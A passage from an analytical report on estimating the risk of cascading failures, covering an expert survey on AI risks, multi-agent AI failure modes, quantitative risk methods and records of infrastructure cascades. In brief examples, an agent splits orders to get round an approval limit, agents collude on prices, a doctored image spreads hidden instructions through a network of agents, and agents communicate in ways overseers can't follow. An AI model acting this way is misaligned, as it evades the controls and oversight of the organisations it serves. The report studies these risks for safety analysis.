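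The Lancaster blackout was minor by the infrastructure column alone. But MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, so a power cut across several countries counts as catastrophic even if few people die. An expert who worries about large blackouts could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anything like a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

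The financial threshold appears to include harm that builds up gradually. The team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. If small errors by interacting agents cost $20 billion a year, the losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any large cascade. The panel's probability of catastrophe from multi-agent risks is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a large cascade.

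The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the team turned the points into an average:

expected severity = Σ (level × probability of that level)

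One expert might put all 100 points on "substantial", while another puts 20 on "negligible", 60 on "substantial" and 20 on "catastrophic". Both answers have an expected severity of 3, but only the second includes a chance of catastrophe, which is one in five. A ranking by expected severity can therefore hide the difference that matters most for cascades.

### Where multi-agent risks ranked

The panel did not place multi-agent risks among its five most severe. The paper gives their exact ratings only in charts, but its statements about all 24 risks limit what those ratings can be. The table compares these limits with the ratings for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to cause mass harm, for instance through deception or hacking.

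| Measure | Dangerous capabilities | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severity, business as usual | 3.49 | At most 3.44 |
| Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.5% | Between 5% and about 18% |
| Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Share of all experts naming it among their top three concerns | 21.6% | At most 21.6% |

The 18% upper limit comes from two of the paper's findings. Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. Mitigations reduced four other risks the most, by 8 to 10 percentage points, so multi-agent risks could hardly have started above 18%. Even the lower limit, a 5% chance over five years, is a serious risk at about 1% a year.

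The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable across the 24 risks. The panel gave finance a high vulnerability score for AI safety failures, the broad group that includes multi-agent risks.

These ratings cannot show how agents might affect a power or telephone network, because one sector combines utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, and another combines telecoms with publishing and films. An expert who thought agents could disrupt the grid but not shops had to give both the same score.

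### Why interacting agents worry the experts

Saeri and colleagues published five comments on multi-agent risks. They chose comments that reflected patterns across several experts but differed from one another, so the selection shows the range of reasoning, not how common each view was.

One expert expects people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and to depend on them too heavily to switch them off and find out what went wrong. The expert compares this to releasing an invasive species, and sees it as a main way humans could lose control over important decisions, which is a separate risk on the list.

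Switching off the Lancaster substation was possible because a single company controlled it and people could manage without it for a day or two. Thousands of firms may run the agents in a large ecosystem, and none of them can suspend the others' agents. But the expert also assumes that firms will lose the ability to work without agents by 2030. Managers could estimate whether this will happen in their own organisations.

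A second concern is that agents will reinforce one another's mistakes. An expert on the education sector describes tutoring and writing agents that spread an error through course materials and discussion forums, where other agents pick it up and repeat it. A student who checks the claim in three places may find it confirmed in all three because of the same mistake. This expert first rated education as minimally vulnerable, then raised the rating to highly vulnerable after reading other people's comments.

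In a third comment, an expert worries mainly that agents will coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than people can intervene. The expert considers this more worrying than the sudden rise of one very powerful system.

In a comment on AI systems that pursue their own goals, one panellist predicts a growing number of narrow agents, each working towards a target such as higher profit or a well-run power grid. The panellist expects this to lead to many smaller failures, and so put fewer points on the extreme outcomes than a single powerful system would have justified.

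That reasoning holds only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 firms each lose $200 million through an agent's mistake over five years, for a total of $200 billion. If the mistakes are unrelated, the losses occur at different times, and other firms can cover for the ones in trouble. If all the agents run on the same faulty model, the losses could all fall in the same week, when nobody has spare capacity to help.

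### Whether controls on single agents would be enough

The most reassuring of the five comments describes multi-agent systems more as a catalyst of other risks than as a risk in themselves. On this view, better methods for understanding AI systems would address agents that communicate in ways people can't follow, and proper controls on deployed systems would address agents that coordinate cyberattacks. If that is right, most of the necessary work is already part of making individual systems safe.

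Some cascades support this view. In the earlier example of the faulty demand forecast, a simple limit on order size would stop the error at the purchasing agent, without anyone having to understand the whole chain.

By contrast, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), guidance for organisations from the research body Gradient Institute, warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because interactions can create failures that no single agent would produce.

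Two pricing agents can drive prices up even when each follows its own rule. Suppose one shop's agent always sets its price 10% above a rival's, and the rival's agent always sets its own 5% below the first shop's. Each full round multiplies both prices by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so both have doubled after 16 rounds. Neither agent changes its price by more than 4.5% at a time, so a control that flags sudden jumps would miss the problem.

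A fixed maximum price, which is a control on a single agent, would also stop this loop. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether someone can foresee which limit to set. Foreseeing the limit is easier for prices and order sizes than for the errors in the course materials, which have no obvious maximum. Another panellist, in a comment on dangerous capabilities, argues that separate technical fixes cannot correct failures that arise from feedback between agents and institutions.

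Another option is to control the connections between agents. In one of the five comments, an expert assigns high responsibility to infrastructure providers because they carry the messages between agents and the servers that give agents access to tools. The expert suggests that these companies could be pressed to require authentication for every sensitive request. Authentication would keep out an impostor but not the faulty forecast, which comes from a genuine sender.

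The two scenarios cannot answer this question. The panel expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but Saeri and colleagues described those mitigations only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured stricter testing of each agent, while another pictured rules for how agents interact. The study also did not ask which measures would work.

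### Harm counted under another heading

If multi-agent systems are a catalyst for other risks, their effects are hard to record on a list of separate risks. Suppose two experts both see a 12% chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack, and both think that interacting agents would be essential to two-thirds of such attacks. One counts the attacks only under cyberattacks and gives multi-agent risks a 0% chance of catastrophe. The other also counts the agents' share under multi-agent risks and gives them 8%. Their ratings for multi-agent risks differ by eight percentage points, although they agree on how likely the attacks are and how often agents would be essential to them.

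At least one panellist reasoned like the first expert about a different risk, giving AI's lack of transparency a low rating because the harm it leads to was better captured elsewhere on the list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap or interact, even though the survey put them in distinct categories.

Comments about cascades also appear under other risks on the list. Under "lack of capability or robustness", one panellist describes a bank whose fraud detection fails because of an outage at an infrastructure provider or a fault in the underlying model. Under "lack of transparency", another imagines 100 or 200 linked agents across the United States, Europe and Asia, and asks who could audit them. Both comments are about dependencies between systems, but the severity ratings that go with them count towards those other risks.

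The multi-agent category is too narrow, and it is also too broad because it combines cascades with conflict, collusion and security weaknesses. An expert who fears price-fixing by agents and one who fears a chain of failures could give the same answer. The rating for multi-agent risks therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the panel's probability of a catastrophic cascade.

The separate ratings also don't show how likely the catastrophes are to occur together. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. As with the 18 substations, these figures are consistent with almost any probability of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that this probability is high, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

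An analyst modelling agents would need even more specific estimates, such as how likely one firm's agent is to fail if another firm's has already failed. The survey had no questions about conditional probabilities of this kind.

### What the experts disagree about

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better evidence could resolve from those it could not. They regard vulnerability as largely a factual matter, because evidence can show who is exposed to a risk. But some apparent disagreement about facts may come from the question itself. The panel rated infrastructure providers as minimally vulnerable to most risks, including multi-agent risks, with four exceptions. One panellist objected, in a comment on robustness, that these companies must be highly vulnerable because their failure would have large cascading effects.

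The study defined vulnerability as how exposed an organisation is and how much harm it would suffer. The objector was thinking partly about harm to others. Both answers could be right, because a cloud company might lose little from a two-hour outage that stops thousands of its customers' agents. The harm to customers matters more for a map of dependencies, but the ratings don't include it.

Disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. The paper's example is whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks. If a cloud company carries a faulty forecast from one firm's agent to another's, people can agree on what happened and still disagree about who should have prevented it. The answer depends on how much weight to give distant causes and who should be liable, which another round of evidence would not settle.

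For severity, the experts differed most about the extremes. Their expected severity scores clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic". The published interval for dangerous capabilities gives an idea of how sharply. The average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in that risk answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about

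4.75 × √120 / 1.96 = 27 percentage points

where 4.75 is half the width of the interval. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means that many people were far below the average and a minority far above it. A panel with two-thirds of its members at 2% and one-third at 60% would produce almost the same average and spread. Nobody on such a panel would believe the average.

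The interval measures only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for any mistaken assumption that the whole field shares.

Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, the top of the scale, 81% met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this gap comes from the standard, which required a minimum share of answers to equal the median exactly (60% in the main text, 50% in the supplement). When the median is the highest possible score, at least half the answers must equal it.

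### Specialists or forecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. The blackout panel in Britain supports this choice because its most important judgement depended on experience of running a grid. Someone who has never seen two agents exchange data may not think of a loop like the one between the pricing agents.

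But the panel answered no seed questions, so nobody knows how well calibrated its members are. The paper cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. It adds that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may worry most about their own areas, which are the ones they rated.

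The paper's comparison with outside forecasts is weak. Saeri and colleagues report that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so a panel estimate of 10% would count as consistent with a platform forecast of 1%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people instead of one million.

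The panel's ranking of the risks could be wrong because different people rated different risks. The 34 experts who claimed knowledge of environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which places it above multi-agent risks, a category in which 109 people claimed expertise. Equal exaggeration by both groups would inflate the probabilities without changing the order, but the order could be wrong if the smaller group is more inclined to give high numbers.

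The question about top concerns avoids this problem because all 272 experts chose from the same list, but it also had experts judging risks they knew little about. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may have stood out to them more.

They propose repeating the survey as AI develops and splitting the highest-priority risks into narrower ones. Multi-agent risks might not qualify, because the panel did not rank them near the top. But the case for splitting multi-agent risks is particularly strong, because a separate question about cascading failures would show how much of the rating reflects concern about cascades.

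## Modelling how failures spread between AI agents

The AI experts in the Delphi study gave a single rating to a category that included conflict, collusion and cascading failures. To estimate the probability of a cascade, an analyst needs a specific failure path, from a first error through particular agents to a harmful result. Infrastructure panels could start with a known substation and the pumping station it powers, but AI agent researchers are still working out which paths exist.

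*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as when they are sellers in a market.

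One experiment illustrated miscoordination by having language models choose how simulated cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. One model was trained on American rules, which required pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which required pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised model followed its own rules correctly, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

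Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors behind such failures. The three most relevant to cascades are network effects, destabilising dynamics and security weaknesses. The other four are private information, selection pressures, a lack of trust or credible commitments, and goals or abilities that emerge only in a group of agents.

Network effects include errors that build up as agents pass information along. In a small test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each one. It got about 96% right at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. But a 6% loss might look acceptable to someone who checked a single step, and losses compound whatever the rate.

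Feedback loops are one kind of destabilising dynamic. During one on 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Such systems act much faster than their human supervisors, who have little time to intervene.

Security failures can also spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image entered a network of up to a million agents, and its hidden instructions spread through their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. For instance, if the number of compromised agents doubled every round, it would reach a million after 20 rounds and a billion after 30.

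Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore share faults. A wider mix of models could reduce this common-cause risk, but the driving experiment suggests that it could also increase miscoordination, because the two models failed when their training differed.

None of these examples includes an estimate of how likely serious harm is in real use. Hammond and colleagues say that researchers are still uncovering the specific causal pathways, so experts' probability estimates today can cover only part of the risk.

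### Agents under one organisation's control

The problem is easiest to manage when one organisation controls how every agent is set up and used. Gradient Institute's guidance, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers this case and describes six failure modes. The examples in the table are fictional.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Later agents build on an earlier agent's error | A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105,000, and three other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks |
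| Communication failure | Agents interpret the same message differently | A grid agent reports only that a substation is "stable", by which it means out of immediate danger but still fragile. Another agent takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on the same model fail on the same input | Five fraud-detection agents all miss a new kind of fraud |
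| Conformity bias | Agents accept and reinforce one another's errors | A planning panel adopts one agent's preference for social media and ignores better sales channels |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent ignores what the others know or will do | One agent stocks up on games consoles while another raises their price by 250%, so they don't sell |
| Mixed motives | Agents have targets that conflict | An inventory agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to get round a cash-flow agent's $10,000 approval limit |

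The likely failure modes depend partly on how the organisation arranges its agents. If a central agent divides a job among specialists, its mistakes affect all of them, and the specialists may not see enough of the job to notice. Conformity bias is a greater concern in a group that works through open discussion, and mixed motives matter more when departments run their own agents. An analyst who has limited time with experts could start with the failure modes most likely under the organisation's arrangement, although all six are worth considering.

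The guidance recommends that organisations test first in simple simulations, then in an isolated copy of the working environment, then in a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally in full use with monitoring. Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before, but a failure could do more damage at each successive stage.

These simulations run the real agents in an artificial environment, so an organisation can give its agents the same task a thousand times and count the failures. This is a major advantage over modelling infrastructure, since CReDo could not repeatedly flood a pumping station to see how often it failed. The repetition is necessary because an agent may respond differently to identical inputs.

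Observing rare failures still takes many runs. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, the analyst needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The guidance therefore also recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately create difficult conditions, for example by inserting a malfunctioning agent, withholding information or cutting off a tool. Such tests can measure how often the whole group fails when one agent malfunctions, but analysts need records or experts to estimate how often an agent will malfunction in normal use.

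The results may also not hold outside the simulation, so the guidance suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n, with a larger n for complex settings that are hard to simulate. If agents fail in 2% of simulations and n is 5, the estimate for real use is 10%. Choosing n takes judgement, so a panel could estimate it as it would a probability.

A safety factor doesn't help if the failure never occurred in the simulation, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. The analyst should instead start with the highest failure rate consistent with the results. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a true rate of 0.3% is still plausible, since it would produce no failures about 5% of the time. Multiplying that rate by a safety factor of 5 gives a cautious estimate of 1.5%.

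After a failure, the agents' messages and logs can help the analyst trace how it spread, but an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its action. A second language model can read the logs much faster than people can, but the guidance recommends checking its judgements against human ones, and checking again whenever the agents' tasks or models change.

### Ecosystems with many owners

No one can run such tests on a whole ecosystem of agents with different owners, because no one can list all the agents. A retailer sees the messages from its supplier's agent but may not know which model the agent runs on or where it got its information. Infrastructure companies also keep their network maps private, but each company has a map of its own network.

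The links between agents can also change without anyone planning it. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may come to prefer dealing with other AI systems to dealing with people, which could give some agents a more central role than their owners intended. A developer's update could connect or disconnect many agents at once.

They discuss two kinds of record that could partly replace the missing map. "Ecosystem graphs" document which products depend on which models and datasets, and could show where many firms might share a fault. Identifiers for individual agents could help investigators follow an error from one firm to the next. Until such records exist, a panel could estimate features of the whole population, such as the share of suppliers' agents that run on the same model.

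Scenarios are another way to study an ecosystem without a complete list. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS use them to look for emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its separate parts. They focus on behaviour that could harm a large part of society. The study combines examples from earlier research with two new scenarios, one about social welfare and one about a smart grid, an electricity network in which software helps balance supply and demand. They also developed Agentology, a graphical language with two types of diagram for showing patterns of behaviour among interacting agents.

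In the smart grid, Darius and colleagues identify four patterns:

- trading agents follow one another and make the market volatile
- agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement
- different kinds of agents interact and make the market chaotic
- agents develop their own ways of communicating.

To see how the first pattern could arise, suppose 20,000 household agents each start charging a 5-kilowatt battery when the price of electricity falls below the same level. Demand jumps by 100 megawatts, the price rises and all the agents stop charging, which brings the price down again. Each agent is doing what its owner wants. A map of messages between agents would not show the connection, because the agents affect one another only through the price.

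A remedy for one pattern may not work for another. The household agents would be less likely to act together if they responded at different prices or after random delays. But making the agents more varied would not by itself prevent the third pattern, which arises from interactions between different kinds of agents.

The scenarios identify what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it would happen. For that, an analyst would need several kinds of expert. People who build trading agents could estimate how many agents would respond to the same signal and how quickly, while grid engineers could say how large a sudden change in demand the network can absorb.

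### Putting numbers on a scenario

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for turning scenarios into estimates of harm. They developed it at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, mainly by studying how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. The basic formula is

risk = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the full sequence follows × resulting harm

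The procedure has six steps.

1. The analyst chooses a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk. For cyberattacks, each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. The analyst breaks each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. These are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
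3. Estimates of these quantities with little or no use of AI provide a baseline.
4. The analyst chooses indicators of how much an AI model could help, such as its score on a hacking benchmark.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change for a model with a given score.
6. A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random thousands of times, to produce a distribution of possible harm.

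Suppose 20 groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, each assuming that the previous steps succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 5% of the time. If each successful attack causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model multiplies one step's probability of success by 1.5, the expected damage rises to $15 million a year. If it does the same for all three steps, the expected damage rises to about $34 million.

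The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method, and give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. If an expert's errors are linked, drawing the values independently would make the range for total damage too narrow, as in the storm example.

The indicators are useful because AI models change often. Once experts have judged how benchmark scores relate to the probability of success, the analyst can update the estimate for a new model without convening another panel. A company could do the same for its agents by linking scores on an error-checking test to the probability that an agent passes on a mistake. But the link could change if a new model got better at the test without getting better at catching mistakes in its actual work.

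Murray and colleagues describe their extensive work on cyberattacks as validation of the method. That work can show that analysts are able to complete the six steps, but accuracy is harder to establish, and the researchers acknowledge that few data exist on harm directly linked to AI. They suggest comparing predictions with later losses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but annual losses hardly change, the analyst should review the model. This comparison works best for frequent losses and would reveal little about a rare cascade.

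They do not claim that the method applies to diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. A rapid chain of errors between three agents is less diffuse and could fit the formula as a series of steps. Two agents that keep changing their behaviour in response to each other would not fit, because their interaction is a loop with no fixed sequence of steps to multiply.

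### Residual risk along one path

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) score the risk that remains on a failure path after an organisation adds controls. They describe a path as a series of steps, each of which combines one of seven layers (physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time) with one of five kinds of failure (corruption, delay, omission, replay and coupling abuse). In their banking example, a corrupted record or instruction enters an agent's data and distorts its decision. A delay in the review then lets the error reach the bank's external work.

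The score is

R = (F × R_i × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, R_i is how exposed the path is, and E is how easily the weakness can be exploited. S is the severity of the final result, and A is how much the failure spreads on the way. K is the effect of the controls:

K = probability of catastrophe without the controls / probability of catastrophe with them

Karim and colleagues calculate K with a Markov model, in which a system moves at random between conditions such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. In their warehouse example, controls reduce the probability that a robot reaches catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, so K is 1.53. For the banking agent, controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 30% to 22%, so K is 1.34. The model lets experts estimate how quickly a control detects and contains a failure, which is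 more concrete than rating the control out of ten.

The final scores were about 2.56 million for the robot and 0.97 million for the banking agent, a ratio of 2.65. Multiplying only the severity and spread values for each system gives a ratio of 2.64, so the comparison depends almost entirely on those two assigned values, and the more elaborate calculation of K hardly affects it. Karim and colleagues say the scores are only for comparison, not estimates of actual loss, and that future work should replace expert-assigned values with measured ones.

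They also treat the quantities in the formula's numerator as independent, which could distort the score. Suppose a threat arises once a month for half the year, with a 10% chance of success each time, and three times a month for the other half, with a 50% chance. Multiplying the average frequency by the average success rate gives 0.6 successes a month, but the true average is 0.8.

A separate penalty covers the time a system spends degraded without anyone being able to see it. The penalty made almost no difference over 0.75 seconds, but it became the largest part of the score in simulations of a 12-hour hospital shift. Agents that keep producing plausible but wrong output could build up the same kind of hidden risk.

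Karim and colleagues prove that any valid path with well-defined inputs has a well-defined score. The theorem covers one path at a time, and they acknowledge that it does not yet cover the overlapping controls that occur when several agents work together.

### Three agents and one blind spot

A single path through three agents shows why overlapping controls matter. Suppose one agent reads an invoice, a second approves it and a third pays it. Each agent has a chance to catch an error in the invoice, and each misses 20% of such errors when tested alone. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss an error is

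0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three agents share one blind spot, they miss exactly the same errors, and the probability that an error gets past all of them is 20%. In Karim and colleagues' terms, each agent alone has a K of 5. Multiplying the three values gives a combined K of 125, but with a shared blind spot the combined K is still 5. Karim and colleagues allow this multiplication only as an approximation for controls that work separately.

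The 20% miss rates are consistent with either result, or with anything in between. The probability could even be zero, if no error fell into all three agents' blind spots. A simple model for the cases between 0.8% and 20% assumes that some errors fool all three agents and that the agents miss the remaining errors independently:

P(all three miss) = s + (1 − s) × ((0.2 − s) / (1 − s))³

Here s is the share of all errors that fall in the common blind spot.

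| Share of each agent's misses that come from the common blind spot | s | Probability that all three miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% |
| One in twenty | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| One in four | 0.05 | 5.4% |
| Half | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| All | 0.20 | 20% |

Even if only one in twenty of each agent's misses comes from the common blind spot, the risk is twice what it would be if the agents' misses were independent. If half of them do, adding a fourth agent of the same kind reduces the risk only from 10.1% to 10.0%.

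An analyst who relies on experts should therefore ask them how likely the third agent is to miss an error that the first two have missed. This probability is 20% if the agents miss errors independently, but 91% if half of each agent's misses come from the blind spot they share.

An organisation that runs all three agents can measure this instead. It can give the same faulty invoices to each agent separately and count how often all three miss the same error. It can then run the agents in sequence, so that the later agents see the earlier decisions. If all three now miss the same error more often, the later agents are probably deferring to the earlier ones.

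The remedy depends on which problem the two tests reveal. If the agents share a blind spot, the organisation could use a different model for one of the checks, although models from different developers may still share training data and weaknesses. If later agents defer to earlier ones, the organisation could hide the earlier decisions from them. Experts are still needed to choose realistic errors for the tests, because agents that catch every misspelled company name may all miss a well-made forgery.

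### Which infrastructure methods carry over

Scenarios that set a boundary, as in Preliminary Interdependency Analysis, work for agents as well as for power networks. Questions about recovery also work for both, because the answers depend largely on people. A payroll manager can estimate how long her staff would take to notice wrong payments, and how long they could pay everyone by hand, without knowing how the payroll agent works.

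Noisy-OR and Bayesian networks can also model how failures spread between AI agents, as long as the agents' behaviour is stable and the analyst includes their shared weaknesses. Within one organisation, analysts can use tests to estimate many of the probabilities that infrastructure analysts have to elicit from experts.

The inoperability model is less suitable for AI agents because it measures lost output. An agent that processes every invoice on time but gets a third of them wrong has an inoperability of zero. An analyst could instead measure the share of outputs that are wrong, which makes sense for routine invoices but not for a single disastrous contract.

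A greater difficulty is that agents, unlike floods, can adapt to the measures meant to control them. In the guidance's example, the inventory agent found a way round the approval limit. An expert's estimate of how often that limit would stop an excessive order could have been right on the first day and wrong a month later. Longer simulations would help, as would controls that don't depend on predicting how a failure will spread, such as the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too far. Hammond and colleagues also cite research in which unpredictable, chaotic behaviour became more common as the number of learning agents grew, though they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems.

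Two substations of the same design differ in site, age and repair history, but thousands of AI agents can be identical, so a single cause can make them all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies fail every day, and the company can plan for that. If the failures all have the same cause, all 10,000 copies fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. The 1% estimate is correct in both cases, but in the second case a spare copy is useless as a backup because it would fail too.

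New model releases limit how long estimates remain valid. A substation may stay much the same for years, but the Gradient Institute guidance calls for retesting any agent after a software update. An expert's record on seed questions about the old version may also be a poor guide to their judgement of the new one. The analyst can often keep the estimates of recovery times and damage, but has to recheck the error rates, shared blind spots and links between agents.

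The timing of updates also affects the risk. If every agent switches to a new version on the same day, a fault in it affects all of them at once. If a company updates 5% of its agents each day and finds the fault on the second day, only 10% have it. But agents on different versions then have to work together and may misunderstand one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to control whether the most important systems update together or separately. Tests can help compare the two approaches once a new version exists. Before then, a company can only ask experts how likely the next release is to introduce a serious shared fault.

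## Comparing expert judgements with recorded failures

Checking expert judgements about cascades requires records of how failures spread, but most companies log only their own faults. News reports provide some of the missing information. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, collected them in a database that it updated daily. By June 2009 the database covered more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide. In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) searched the European ones for patterns.

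### Which failures spread

*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) analysed news reports of incidents and found that cascades were fairly common, contrary to what most people in the field thought. But the cascades followed a few one-way paths around energy and telecoms, and most stopped quickly. Luiijf and colleagues also found that fewer sectors drive cascades than many dependency models suggest, and that the press hardly ever reported a two-way interdependency. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) summarises similar statistics and adds that a failure rarely reaches systems four or five steps away.

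They also describe a typical case, a flood in Rome in 2004 that was apparently the incident behind the Rome model. A broken pipe flooded a large telecoms site, knocking out the main power supply, the backup generators and the batteries. Fiumicino airport had to close its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and the local power company could no longer monitor and control its network remotely. All of these organisations were one step away from the telecoms site.

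The frequency of cascades depends on how the analyst counts them. *Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009) uses about six years of TNO's reports from the UK and measures the size of each incident by the number of infrastructures affected. A blackout that spreads from one substation to the next stays within one infrastructure, so its size is 1. If a power failure stops telecoms, which then causes another power failure, the size is 3, counting power twice.

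The study recorded 19 British incidents that spread to another infrastructure. It gives two totals for all incidents, 125 and 203, without explaining the difference, so the share that spread was either 15% or 9%. Even if 125 is the right total, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, because there were only 19 cases.

Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles then fitted two models to estimate the probability of larger cascades. One assumes that all incidents are alike, and the other that some are more likely to spread than others. In both models, the probability of a cascade falls nearly exponentially as its size increases. The table uses invented figures to show why the difference between such models matters. In both columns, 15% of incidents spread at least once.

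| Further infrastructures affected, one after another | Every incident has a 15% chance of spreading at each step | One incident in ten has a 60% chance at each step, the others 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 15% | 15% |
| At least two | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| At least four | 0.05% | 1.3% |

The probability of a long cascade is about 26 times as high in the last column. But among 125 incidents, we would expect about three to spread at least twice under the first assumption and six under the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The records can therefore test an expert's estimate of how often failures spread at all, but they provide little evidence about the largest cascades. Experts could help by explaining what makes some incidents more likely to spread.

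### What news reports leave out

Newspapers cover dramatic failures and ignore most of the others. Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles note that smaller incidents are documented poorly, if at all. Suppose 1,050 failures happen in a year and 50 of them spread to another infrastructure. If the press reports 60% of those 50 but only 5% of the other 1,000, a database built from press reports will contain 30 cascades among 80 incidents. Cascades will seem to make up 38% of failures, when the true share is about 5%.

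Reporters can also miss that a failure spread. If they mention the second infrastructure in only half of the 30 cascades, the apparent share falls to 19%. That is still too high, but it could be too low if they left out the second infrastructure more often. Without a separate count of failures, an analyst can't tell which bias is larger.

Two-way effects are especially easy to miss. Dead telephones are obvious during a power cut, but a reporter would have to ask the repair crews whether the loss of telephones was delaying their work. Ouyang (2014), in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems*, lists this effect among the common evidence from six major disasters. In Hull in 2007, according to Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, flooding cut the electricity to some of the pumps that protected the city, which caused more flooding. Such loops are scarce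 in press reports, which may be partly because journalists miss them.

The database also contains only failures. If a hospital's generator works during a power cut, there is no incident to report, although the hospital depends on the grid. An expert who maps that dependency is right, even if it never appears in the news.

Official records avoid some of these problems. The EU's cybersecurity agency publishes an annual report on telecoms incidents. National regulators helped to review the latest, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025). But to follow a failure from telecoms to water, an analyst would need a matching record from the water companies. Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles found that nobody in Britain was clearly responsible for collecting consistent data across sectors.

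### Why experts see more links

Experts see many more links between infrastructure failures than appear in news reports. In Turoff and colleagues' study of sixteen infrastructure failures, at least one expert saw an influence in each of 185 or more of the 240 possible links. In the databases, a few paths from energy and telecoms appear to cover most real cascades.

Part of the difference arises because the experts in that study were asked to consider the worst outcome for each infrastructure, while most of the recorded cascades ended quickly. In Abdelgawad and Gonzalez's simulation, only the longer failures had indirect effects. If real failures behave the same way, a database of mostly short failures would contain few indirect effects even if the experts' maps were correct.

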